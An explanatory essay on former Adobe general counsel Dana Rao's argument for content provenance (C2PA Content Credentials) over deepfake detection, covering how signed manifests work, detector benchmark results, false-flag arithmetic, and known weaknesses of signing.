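# Dana Rao on provenance, deepfake detection and watermarking

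## Dana Rao's role, and how the three methods work

Dana Rao, Adobe's top lawyer from 2018 to 2024, argued that society should spend less effort trying to spot fake media and more helping honest people show that theirs is real. In a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* interview, which To Vima reprinted, he asked, "how do we help people prove what's true?"

Rao was concerned with deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings that someone makes or alters with AI so that they pass for real. His answer was provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and what people and programs did to it. Adobe promotes a version called Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed provenance information attached to a file that a viewer can open and read. Rao compared them to a nutrition label.

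### Rao and Adobe

Rao was an engineer before he was a lawyer. The official biography from Adobe (2024) lists a degree in electrical engineering, a law degree, a first job as a patent attorney and 11 years at Microsoft, where he oversaw patents for the entertainment and devices division. He then ran intellectual property and litigation at Adobe for six years and became general counsel in June 2018. The second title, chief trust officer, came later, when he took charge of Adobe's cybersecurity engineers as well. He explained this on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, in an interview whose transcript appears in AIPressRoom's *Adobe general counsel Dana Rao on AI, copyright*. By then he had about 700 people under him, half of them in security. He also liked to set problems for Adobe's image scientists. (One of these was to build a deepfake detector, and the poor result is a large part of why he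 turned to provenance.)

Rao left Adobe in autumn 2024. According to Governance Intelligence's *Adobe appoints former Disney and Roku lawyer Pentland as CLO* (2025), Adobe's head of personnel, Gloria Chen, stepped in that September, and Louise Pentland took over the legal department in May 2025.

Two similarly named organisations come up whenever Rao discusses this. In *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019. The CAI is a coalition that recruits members and promotes Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which launched in February 2021, produces the technical standard. A CAI representative on TVNewsCheck's *Talking TV* described C2PA as a merger of the CAI's work with Project Origin, a parallel effort led by Microsoft and the BBC. People also use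 "C2PA" for the standard itself, which had reached version 2.3 when the organisation marked its fifth anniversary (C2PA, 2026).

Adobe sells Photoshop, the best-known program for altering photographs, and since March 2023 it has also offered Firefly, which generates images from typed descriptions. Rao told *Decoder* that "Adobe doesn't make any money off of any of this technology", which seems right for the standard, since anyone may implement it without paying a royalty. Adobe still has a considerable indirect interest. Its customers edit pictures for a living, so it benefits if people continue to believe edited pictures, and it does better if those pictures are labeled than if the editing tools are restricted.

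Rao's Senate testimony makes Adobe's commercial interest fairly plain. He presented the same technology as a way for artists to claim credit, to refuse the use of their work in AI training and to show which parts of an image a human made, all of which Adobe's paying customers want. He also asked Congress to write provenance requirements into AI law for everyone who makes, uses or distributes content. Adobe has since built a product on the standard, Content Authenticity for Enterprise, which is aimed at brands and publishers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* mentions its launch. Jones (2024), in *Adobe says its war on deepfakes*, suggested that many other firms might not want to cede power to Adobe.

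### Detection, provenance and watermarking

Rao's example on *Decoder* was a news photograph of President Biden meeting President Zelenskyy. Someone who sees it in their feed might wonder whether the meeting happened. Software can help in three different ways.

A deepfake detector estimates, from patterns in a picture's pixels alone, how likely it is that AI made the picture or that somebody manipulated it. Some of these estimates are wrong. The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to prepare the picture beforehand, so it can be tried on any picture from anyone, including someone trying to deceive.

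Provenance software reads a signed record of who vouches for a picture and what they have done to it, then checks whether the signature matches. It doesn't assess whether the picture looks plausible. The method works only if somebody attached a record in the first place. If the photographer's camera didn't, the reader learns nothing about the meeting either way.

In watermarking, an image generator or editing program changes the pixels or sound very slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but matching software can look for later. Google, for example, marks AI content with SynthID (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). A watermark can flag a picture as machine-made. It can also work as a lookup number for a provenance record stored elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable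 Content Credentials* describes a demonstration in which a browser extension reads the watermark and fetches the full record.

News coverage often confuses provenance metadata with watermarking. Jones, writing in *Fortune*, misleadingly called Content Credentials a "digital watermark" and Adobe's project an industry-wide watermarking tool. Content Credentials show viewers a small "CR" symbol backed by metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture, whereas a watermark is in the picture itself. This matters because anyone can delete metadata without changing the picture.

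### How a Content Credential works

When the photographer presses the shutter, a camera that supports the standard records a set of statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. C2PA calls these assertions. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types and allows makers to add their own. Every record must contain two assertions: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", which ties the record to that exact file.

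The binding uses a hash, a short code that the camera computes from the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. According to C2PA's explainer, it is practically impossible for another file to match, by accident or by design.

The camera then gathers the assertions into a structure called a claim, which contains hashes of them, and signs the claim. For this it needs two keys, which are long numbers generated as a pair. The private key stays secret inside the device, and the public key can go to anybody. Only the private key can produce the signature, while the public key is enough to check it. In symbols, leaving out some layers:

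- the camera computes h = Hash(photo);
- it puts h and the other statements into the claim, and computes s = Sign(private key, claim);
- the viewer's software computes Hash(photo) again from the copy it received, compares the result with h, and runs Verify(public key, claim, s).

Because the hashes are nested, one signature covers everything. If somebody repaints a face, the photo no longer matches h. If they replace h to hide the edit, the signature on the claim no longer verifies, and they can't make a new one without the camera's private key.

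A forger could generate their own key pair and sign the doctored version with that. This is why the camera also attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a given public key belongs to a given signer. Web browsers use the same certificate format, X.509, to check that a bank's website really belongs to the bank. C2PA introduced an official list of trusted authorities with version 2.0 of its standard in January 2024, and now runs the list through a conformance programme that holds authorities and product makers to security requirements. If the forger made their own certificate, the signature would be mathematically valid, but the certificate would not come from an authority on the list.

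Certificates expire, which would be a problem for a photograph meant to last. A trusted timestamping service can confirm that the record existed while the certificate was still valid. If the camera was offline at the time, a program can add this confirmation later.

The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest. In the C2PA specification's worked example, the camera embeds the whole manifest in the JPEG file. A viewer's software then recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate authority on the trust list. If these checks succeed, the record is intact and comes from a recognised signer, but the picture may still not be true.

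In C2PA's workflow, the hardware or software that created or edited an image signs the credential with its own key. Rao told the *Journal* that a credential "will tell you who made the image", which could suggest that the photographer signs it. But the core standard does not cover the identity of particular people, and adding a photographer's name takes an extension. Rao treated the name as optional. In the same interview, he said that somebody photographing abuses under a dictatorship could leave it out and keep the place, time and edits, though viewers would then trust the picture less.

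### One photograph, from camera to newspaper

On *Decoder*, Rao described a photo going from a Leica camera to Photoshop to the website of *The Wall Street Journal*.

The Leica signs the first manifest at the moment of capture. When the photographer opens the file in Photoshop with Content Credentials switched on, the program checks the Leica's manifest and records the result in a new one, which lists the original photograph as an "ingredient". The photographer brightens the faces and trims the edge. Either change breaks the match with the Leica's hash, as intended, so on export Photoshop lists the edits, computes a new hash of the finished picture and signs the new manifest. If an editor at the newspaper makes further changes in a program that supports the standard, that program repeats the process. The newspaper's publishing system must then keep the manifest attached to the file. A reader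 can click the CR symbol to see the history. Rao also described a website where a slider moves between the original and the published version.

The nutrition-label comparison hides the fact that the reader's software can fully check only the most recent manifest. To check the Leica's hash, it would need the Leica's original pixels, which the published file doesn't usually include. The reader relies instead on Photoshop's signed note that the original passed its check when the photographer imported it. Rao called the whole arrangement "a chain of trust", which is fairly literal, since each program attests to what it received. If somebody crops the picture in a program that doesn't support credentials, the crop goes unrecorded, and C2PA treats the next signer as implicitly attesting to it.

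When Rao gave that interview, the weak point was the last stage, where news sites and social platforms show images to the public. Jones reported in January 2024 that *The New York Times*, the Associated Press and Reuters had all committed to the initiative, yet the images on their websites showed no credentials. Rao explained that the pictures have to come from a supported camera. He said there had been a lot of progress "on the capture side" and that "we need to get there on the consumption side", meaning the sites and platforms.

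### Who attaches credentials in 2026

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) has grown quickly. Rao told the Senate in July 2023 that it had 1,500 members. The CAI's *5,000 members* (2025) dates the 4,000th member to late 2024 and the 5,000th to eight months later, and the CAI's review of 2025 counts more than 6,000. C2PA said in its anniversary announcement that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications" of Content Credentials. This appears to be the membership figure presented as a measure of use. Joining is free, and some prominent backers have yet to ship anything.

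Cameras show the gap well. Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, surveyed the makers on December 2, 2026:

| Maker | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sony | Ten listed models can sign still photographs, with a paid licence |
| Leica | Signing built into several cameras |
| Canon | A system for news organisations, since May 2026 |
| Nikon | Suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw; not yet back |
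| Fujifilm, Panasonic | Back the standard; no product yet |

Sony had reserved its service for news organisations until that day. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, individual photographers can now buy the signing licence for $24.99 a year, and the service can also use depth information to show that the camera faced a three-dimensional scene and not a screen. Sony also co-chairs C2PA. For video, the CAI points to Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional camera that attaches credentials as it records.

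Phones matter more than any of these because far more people own a phone than a Leica. Google's Pixel 10 supports C2PA credentials, and the CAI considers its 2025 launch the point when provenance reached millions of ordinary users.

Adobe's Firefly image generator attaches credentials automatically, while Jones found that Photoshop and Lightroom left the choice to the user. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to add them to pictures from DALL·E 3, then its image generator. Gregory names OpenAI and Google among the companies using the standard in September 2026, and Pennington reports pledges of support from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A pledge is weaker evidence than a shipped product, but Meta's is a change from early 2024, when Jones listed the company among the notable absentees.

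Platforms can read credentials as well as add them. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee and had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total also includes items TikTok detected through invisible watermarks or creators labelled themselves, so it doesn't measure how many carried a credential.

In September 2026 Apple announced its own approach, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro called Reference Image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes it as moving trust away from C2PA. According to Gregory, who worked on C2PA's guiding principles and was briefed by Apple before the launch, the camera's sensor signs the raw pixels with a key that never leaves the sensor. If the owner wants a viewable copy, Apple's servers check that signature, do the minimum processing and add Apple's own signature, which is the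 same on every Reference Image. Apple also uses an AI model to judge whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor's output, so the provenance system in effect includes a detector.

Rao had told *Decoder* that every smartphone should be able to do this, through C2PA's standard "or some standard like this". Apple's version is similar to C2PA's standard but separate from it, so a picture desk that receives photographs from both an iPhone and a Leica now has two kinds of signature to check.

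## Why Rao thought detection would fail

Adobe's first idea was to build a detector. In the *Wall Street Journal* interview that To Vima reprinted, Rao called this the obvious solution because people want to be told whether a picture is fake. Between 2020 and early 2024, he gave four reasons for dropping the plan. He often combined them, but they are separate claims, and some are stronger than others.

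### Rao's four reasons

**Accuracy.** Adobe's image scientists reported "probably 60 percent accuracy, so not consumer-grade", according to the *Decoder* transcript at AIPressRoom. Rao told the *Journal* that a detector needed to be "like 99% accurate", because nobody would trust one that was often wrong. Both figures are round numbers from conversation. Adobe doesn't seem to have published the test, so outsiders can't tell which fakes the scientists used or how many of the test images were real. If half were fake, tossing a coin would have scored 50%. The work dates from around 2019, so the 60% is best read as an anecdote about an early prototype.

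Vanian (2020), in *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes*, reported Rao's view that an "arms race" between good and bad actors makes it hard to create detectors that work. In Vanian's paraphrase, bad actors keep developing fakes that elude the best software, and the race shows no sign of slowing. Only the words "arms race" are quoted directly from Rao. The ACLU of Florida explains that such a race might happen because a tool that can identify the telltale features of a fake can probably also help someone erase them. A faker can run a picture through the detector, adjust it and try again until it passes.

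In Barrett (2023), *How Adobe plans to help you spot a deepfake*, Rao calls the problem of stopping bad actors from using AI tools to spread misinformation "frankly, insoluble", but that problem is much broader than detection. Rao told Barrett that AI images still contained "a lot of little clues", such as wrong shadows and extra fingers, and Barrett adds that these will fade as the technology improves. That same spring, Rao advised an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to count legs and fingers, and predicted that the AI would soon get the legs right (transcript in CSIS, *We Hold These Truths*).

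Rao told the *Journal* that detection usually happens after the fact. By the time somebody labels a lie, he said, millions of people have seen and believed it, and "You can't unring that bell." He gave no data on how fast fakes spread or how well late corrections work. But his point doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy, since even a perfect detector would have this problem if it ran a day late.

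He also doubted that people look closely at pictures. In March 2023, fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested went viral. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, had made them with the image generator Midjourney. In one, Trump's lower half had merged with a policeman's, including the nightstick. Rao told Barrett that the pictures "didn't look very real" and that people believed them anyway.

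The reason Rao took most seriously was that once people know anything can be faked, they start to doubt real pictures too. He told *Decoder* that "It's the doubt that is more dangerous than the deepfake", and he had warned Vanian in 2020 that people "will not believe the lies nor the truth". His example was the Israel-Hamas war, where viewers wondered whether the events in images had happened at all. Catching fakes does little for someone with a real picture, because even a good detector can only report that it found nothing suspicious and can't show where the picture came from.

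### What 99% accuracy would mean

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 10,000 (1%) are fake and 990,000 are real. A detector that is right 99% of the time on both kinds flags 9,900 of the fakes. It also flags 1% of the real images, which is another 9,900, so half of the images it flags are real.

In general, if a share p of the images is fake, and the detector flags a share s of the fakes and a share f of the real images, then

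chance that a flagged image is fake = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The answer depends heavily on p. A newsroom that examines only suspicious clips might find that half of them are fake, and then the same software does far better:

| Share that is fake | Detector's accuracy | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 60% | 6,000 | 396,000 | 1.5% |
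| 50% | 99% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 300,000 | 200,000 | 60% |

Rao's 99% is, if anything, too lenient for a social media feed. For 99 in 100 flags to be correct there, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real image in 10,000. In the newsroom, 99% would be excellent, but a tool at 60% is not much good there and is useless on the feed.

The same arithmetic weakens the point about doubt. In the newsroom, a clip that a 99% accurate detector passes has a 99% chance of being real, which should reassure a reasonable editor. With a 60% accurate detector, the chance is only 60%. Rao's worry about doubt therefore depends partly on his worry about accuracy, at least for people who would trust a good detector.

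A platform could avoid catching fakes too late by checking every upload before anyone sees it, but most of those images would be real, so most of its flags would probably be wrong. If it waited until users or reporters found something suspicious, its flags would be much more reliable, but the fake would already have spread. Rao never quite connected lateness and false flags this way, though together they make a stronger case than either does alone.

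### How detectors do on fakes from the wild

Rao's 60% figure is old and unpublished, but researchers have since published many tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people shared in 2024, taken from 88 websites and covering 52 languages. Most of the material reached the team because social media users, or users of the non-profit detection site TrueMedia.org, suspected AI manipulation. That makes it a harder test than a random sample of the internet, and closer to what a newsroom would check.

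The team measured detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. On the academic datasets their developers had used, the open-source detectors scored close to 1. On the new material, their AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. GenConViT, the best of the video detectors, fell from 0.96 to 0.63. AASIST, an audio detector, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, worse than random guessing.

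Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org, and the best ones were right on 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. These scores are well above Rao's 60% but well below his 99%. The audio score is probably too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label the hardest recordings. Chandra and colleagues also estimate that human forensic analysts are right at least 90% of the time, but they inferred this from how rarely the team's labelers disagreed with each other, and nobody tested the analysts against known answers.

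A single accuracy figure can hide how many fakes a detector misses and how often its flags are right. The best commercial image detector missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake, in a collection that contained many fakes. An editor could use such a tool, provided they didn't treat a pass as proof that an image was real.

Fakes from 2024 are already out of date. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news events, fact-checks and social posts to collect 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers counted an image as fake only if they had evidence about that particular image, such as the creator's admission or the unedited original. The team tested 24 detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs passed, on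 which random guessing scores 50%.

| Type of detector | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialised image detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Six language-and-image models trained for forensics | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models | 52% | 6% | 73% |

The figures are averages for each group. The first group's average is close to Rao's 60% by coincidence, since the software and images are different, but it does make his number look plausible. One image detector that the team trained itself averaged 95% on eight older tests but got 61% here.

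The best performer was Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, at 79%. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs. If those rates held on the imaginary feed of a million images, it would flag 6,000 fakes and about 15,500 real images, so roughly 28% of its flags would be correct. If half the images were fake, about 97% of its flags would be correct.

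Some of the general models' advantage comes from information outside the picture. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that wildfire. When Yu and colleagues cropped away captions, watermarks and other surroundings, the share of affected fakes that the general models caught fell by 13 percentage points. Information about how an event turned out is often available only after reporters have done their work, so Rao's complaint about timing applies here too. The team also acknowledges that the models may have been exposed to some of these images before.

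Detectors do worst on fakes unlike the ones in their training data. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* gives the reason in the case of audio: a detector learns from a limited number of fakes and struggles with techniques that those didn't include. Tests on images and video show much the same thing:

- In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free was right 99% of the time on images from the old generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 60% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.
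- In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector that had learned from scientific figures made by Google's Nano Banana scored 97.57% on more of the same. On figures from OpenAI's GPT it scored 28.40%.
- Erokhin and Komendantova (2026), in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes*, list results for a widely used face detector, Xception, whose AUC drops from 0.945 on familiar data to 0.772 on unfamiliar data.

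Erokhin and Komendantova add that detectors light enough for a first check of every upload tend to be less accurate. One of these, Meso4, has an AUC of only 0.61 even on familiar data.

### Weak now, or bound to lose?

All this is strong evidence that detectors are weak now, but it doesn't prove that they must always fail. On *Decoder*, Rao claimed only that detection is "always going to be very difficult".

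Retraining helps. When Chandra and colleagues trained the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest, GenConViT's AUC recovered from 0.63 to 0.82 and AASIST's from 0.43 to 0.91. The image detectors improved much less, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from. In *SciFigDetect*, a detector trained on figures from several generators averaged 95.58%, although it was tested on the same generators.

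The detection company BitMind has tried to make retraining continuous. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for producing fakes and others for catching them. BitMind then builds its product from the winning detectors and the fresh fakes. Later versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video on material from generators that an early version had never trained on. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind and were testing their own product. They also report that, when tuned to flag only 1% of real videos, the detector catches just 24% of the fake ones in Deepfake-Eval-2024. At those rates, on a feed where 1% of videos are fake, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

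The mechanism behind the arms race can also help defenders. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a detector to steer an image generator toward pictures that were hard for the detector to classify, then trained the detector on them. It got better at recognising the output of generators that were not in its training data. Newer generators are also not necessarily harder to detect. The detector B-Free did better on GPT-Image-2 (72%) than on GPT-Image-1.5 (60%).

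There are two reasons to think Rao was still roughly right. First, someone has to collect new fakes before a detector can be retrained on them. Miyachi and Uys put the lag in their system at days rather than years, which is impressive, but a fake can spread widely in a few days. Second, small edits leave a detector very little to find. Yu and colleagues had 20 edited pictures paired with the original photographs. In 17 of these pairs, most of the detectors accepted both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a storefront, and someone reportedly submitted the result as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors got both versions right.

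If a generator's pictures were statistically identical to photographs, a detector could not tell the two apart. None of these tests shows that generators have reached that point, and the large gains from retraining suggest that they haven't. It is therefore unproven that detectors must always lose. A much safer claim is that detectors will usually lag behind the newest fakes, which is enough for Rao's case against relying on them for public labels.

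### The case for forensic detection

People who build detectors have a good reply to Rao. Someone running an image generator on their own computer doesn't have to attach a credential, and most honest pictures don't carry one either. Erokhin and Komendantova note that missing provenance doesn't prove manipulation, so somebody still has to examine the content.

Hany Farid, who has worked on forensic techniques for 25 years, makes a similar argument in GetReal Security's *Today’s Fight Against Malicious Digital Media* (2025). He attended an early planning meeting for Rao's project at Adobe in January 2020, privately expected nothing to come of it, and was delighted to be wrong. He now considers Content Credentials "absolutely part of the solution", but says that they don't eliminate the threat from deepfakes and that forensic work remains critical. The Daily Wire's *World's Best Deepfake Expert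 Can't Detect AI Videos* identifies GetReal as Farid's company, so he has a commercial interest in detection, as Adobe does in provenance.

Matt Turek, then deputy director of the information innovation office at DARPA, made a fuller version of the argument at the CSIS event in 2023. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded detection through its MediFor and SemaFor programmes. Turek expected provenance to take a while to spread, because it needs support from the phone's processor, the operating system, the apps, the cloud and the social platforms. Until then, he said, other techniques could fill the gaps. He wanted "defense in depth", using multiple detectors, sometimes tens of them, to look for digital, physical and semantic evidence, so that a faker would have to fool them all. That might be too hard for a lone individual, though a rich government might still manage it. He saw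 a signed record as one more layer, and he wanted investment in detection to continue.

Turek's reasoning works best if different detectors make different mistakes, and the 2026 evidence on that is mixed. In tests by Yu and colleagues, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors passed the same 222 fakes, 37% of the total. The team also paired detectors of different types and counted an image as fake if either one flagged it. This raised balanced accuracy in 103 of 188 pairings, but in the other 85 the extra false alarms cancelled out or outweighed the gain. DARPA's approach drew on a wider range of evidence than these detectors do, so the result doesn't refute Turek, but it does show that adding more detectors isn't enough.

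Rao spoke after Turek at the same event, but the two did not debate. He told the audience "we actually have a solution", meaning provenance. He advised distrusting unsigned messages, saying that if people don't see the authenticity symbol, "then you shouldn't believe it". That rule is for viewers and doesn't help an investigator who has to find out whether a particular unsigned clip is real. An Adobe spokesperson was more modest in Axios' *AI's detection gap opens new vulnerabilities* (2024), saying that Content Credentials "aren't meant to be a detection tool".

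When the *Journal* asked Rao what he would say to companies building AI image detectors, he made one concession, "It's great to continue to research this area", before turning to the problem of late labels. He objected mainly to detection as a consumer product that would judge every picture in everyone's feed. Farid and Turek were defending a narrower use, by specialists who already have a reason to be suspicious and can check the result against other evidence. A positive result is more likely to be correct in that setting, because a larger share of the images being checked is likely to be fake.

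## What a signed record can and cannot prove

Rao expected people viewing news pictures to open the signed record and make up their own minds, and in time to doubt important pictures that had none. In the *Journal* interview at To Vima, he said that nobody has to prove a picture of a cat in a hat, but that "people will expect" proof of important events. He wanted governments to teach the public to look for that proof.

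On The Verge's *Decoder*, the host, Nilay Patel, asked how this would work with modern phone features such as Google's Best Take, which combines several frames of a group so that everybody faces the camera. In the transcript at AIPressRoom, Rao answered that photographers set a "dial of trust". For maximum trust, they use a Leica with no AI in it, switch on Content Credentials and include their name, the date and the place. For a cat picture on Instagram, they don't need to do any of this. Someone who needs people to believe that a volcano erupted in Iceland, he said, should keep AI out of the original shot and edit afterwards, so that viewers can compare the two versions.

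Patel pressed Rao on whether the group picture was a photo at all. He said that an image isn't a photo if it "does not accurately capture the reality of the moment", but shortly afterwards he accepted the composite as an accurate "version of reality". These answers are hard to reconcile, since the people in the picture may never have faced the camera together. The dial is the better idea because it only requires people to disclose what they did to an image, without having to define a photo.

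In July 2023, Rao wrote in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao* that credentials would help consumers make "more informed decisions about whether to trust" what they see. In April 2024, he wrote in *Adobe on Fighting To Restore Trust Online* that he looked forward to a time when people would "know instantly whether something they see online is real or fake". The second claim is much stronger, and it doesn't fit with a dial or with viewers judging for themselves.

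The standard supports only the modest version. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims, which are that software following them can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The paper also says that advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers, and Rao's "know instantly" looks like an example.

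### Four test cases

A photographer pays two people to act out a fight and takes their picture with a signing camera. If the camera is secure, the signature establishes that it captured this image and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the fight was real. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) likewise says that valid credentials can document how a file was produced but don't verify the event.

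**A true but unsigned phone video.** A passer-by films real police violence on a phone that can't sign. There is no signature, so it establishes nothing. How much the viewer should doubt the video depends on how many honest people sign theirs. Suppose the viewer starts out thinking the video equally likely to be real or fake, that a share c of real videos carry credentials, and that fakes never do. On finding no credential, the viewer should conclude that

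chance that the video is real = (1 − c) / (2 − c).

If real and fake videos are equally common and no fakes carry credentials, then when 5% of real videos carry them, a video without one has a 49% chance of being real, so the missing credential hardly matters. When 95% of real videos carry them, the chance falls to 5%. Rao's expectation that people will doubt unsigned news is therefore reasonable if nearly everybody signs, but his advice in 2023 to disbelieve unsigned messages was premature. The relevant share is the one among people in the passer-by's position, so if few phones in that neighbourhood can sign, it doesn't matter how many can elsewhere.

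*Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation* (Gillmor and Stanley, 2024) describes how someone could play an AI-made video on a high-resolution monitor and film it with a signing camera. The signature would prove that the camera recorded what was in front of it, which was a monitor. Sony's depth information should help expose this, but only if the camera records it and somebody checks it.

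Someone can sign a genuine photograph they didn't take by downloading it, opening it in a program that supports credentials, adding their own name and exporting it. The signature establishes that the program handled this file and recorded that name. A trusted timestamp also shows that the file existed by then. Neither shows who took the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that a manifest can contain arbitrary statements, including ones added later by signing the file again.

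This last case weakens Rao's suggestion to the Senate that artists could use credentials to claim credit. The cryptography connects a name to a file, but the claim of authorship still depends on somebody's word. A newspaper could use the same mechanism honestly, by investigating the passer-by's video, deciding that it is real and signing it. Readers would then know that they were relying on the newspaper.

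### Who vouches, and what happened

The obvious objection is that a signature proves who vouches for a picture, not what happened. Rao could accept most of this, since he told the *Journal* that the viewer would always decide what to trust. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, similarly say that how far people should believe signed content depends on how far they trust the signer.

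World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes a mistake by a trusted signer. A media company announced that it was using Content Credentials in its process for verifying video, then had to issue a correction because a social media user had misleadingly edited the "verified" video to include parts of an older, unrelated one.

A decent reply is that the company had put its name to the video, so people knew whom to blame and the company had a reason to correct the record, neither of which is true of an anonymous upload. But this mainly helps people who already know which organisations deserve their trust. In Rao's example of the Biden and Zelenskyy photograph, a reader who trusts *The Wall Street Journal* would probably have believed the picture on its website anyway. The credential is more useful when the picture appears elsewhere, if the credential is still attached.

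### Attacks on signing

All of this assumes that a camera signs only the pictures it took. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates behind its camera credentials after a photographer showed that one of its models could put a valid signature on a picture it hadn't taken. The fault was in the camera, since the mathematics of the signature was sound. Revocation is the standard's remedy for this, and it let Nikon withdraw its endorsement, but it also affected honest photographers who had relied on the same service.

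Neal Krawetz, a forensic analyst who runs the image-checking site FotoForensics, has argued for years that C2PA accepts the signer's statements without verifying them and so can lend authority to a forgery. He has produced forgeries with valid credentials to show this. The World Privacy Forum describes similar demonstrations in which researchers signed forged images of credit card numbers, driving licences and pregnancy tests.

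One of C2PA's main drafters told the World Privacy Forum that most such demonstrations exposed faults in particular products, possibly built on older versions of the standard, and not in the specification itself. This is a fair distinction for an engineer, but it is less comforting to viewers because they deal only with the products.

Young and colleagues think the problem is worst on devices that sign offline. The owner of an ordinary computer can usually modify any program on it, including the one that assembles the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the private key, but it is much less effective at stopping an unauthorised program from using it. They conclude that signatures from cameras and other recorders can't support high confidence unless the device has a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that the rest of the system can't tamper with. Rao's highest setting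 on the dial was a camera, so how much confidence that setting deserves depends on whether the camera has a secure enclave.

C2PA addresses this with the conformance programme it launched in 2025. Under version 2.3 of the standard, a signing certificate can reflect how secure the device is, and a viewer's software could display weak and strong signatures differently. Young and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well the public will understand these levels.

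They also describe an attack that leaves every signature intact. Someone takes a genuine photograph, uses an AI tool to change an unimportant patch of it, and lets the tool sign the result. The new record accurately shows that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces this to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edit is and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. Rao's slider between original and edited versions would show this well, but only to people who open it.

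### People without the right device

Patel asked Rao whether credentials would create two classes of camera, the expensive ones that people trust and the phones on which Patel said social justice movements had been built. Rao replied, "We don't see classes," and said everyone should join. He pointed to Qualcomm's announcement that its Snapdragon phone chips would support the standard.

He was right about the direction, as the Pixel 10 and iPhone 18 Pro show, but many people will keep older or cheaper phones for years. Gillmor and Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ask whether viewers will dismiss a video of official abuse because the person filming lived in a developing country or a poor American neighbourhood and couldn't afford an approved device.

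Rao's reply that everyone should join doesn't fully answer this objection. As the formula above shows, an unsigned video looks more suspicious as more people sign. Wider adoption therefore makes things worse for whoever is still left out, at least if viewers don't know why the credential is missing, and in a fast-moving feed they usually won't.

Gillmor and Stanley have a related worry about software. They imagine a child who writes an image editor at home and signs the pictures it exports. A newspaper editor can't know whether the child will keep the key secret or sign only authentic work, so in practice people would trust only tools from large companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. The standard is free to implement, but the child still needs a certificate that other people's software will accept. According to the World Privacy Forum, very little was public as of July 2025 about who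 managed C2PA's trust list or how they tested applicants. More openness would help, but some gatekeeping seems unavoidable because a list that anybody could join would also admit forgers.

The two ACLU writers would rather people relied on social context, meaning who posted a picture, whether they have a reason to lie, and whether anyone disputes it. They note that newspapers still print photographs decades after Photoshop appeared. Their advice is sensible for a picture from a known source, but it helps much less with a stranger's video of a breaking event, where Rao thought doubt would do the most damage.

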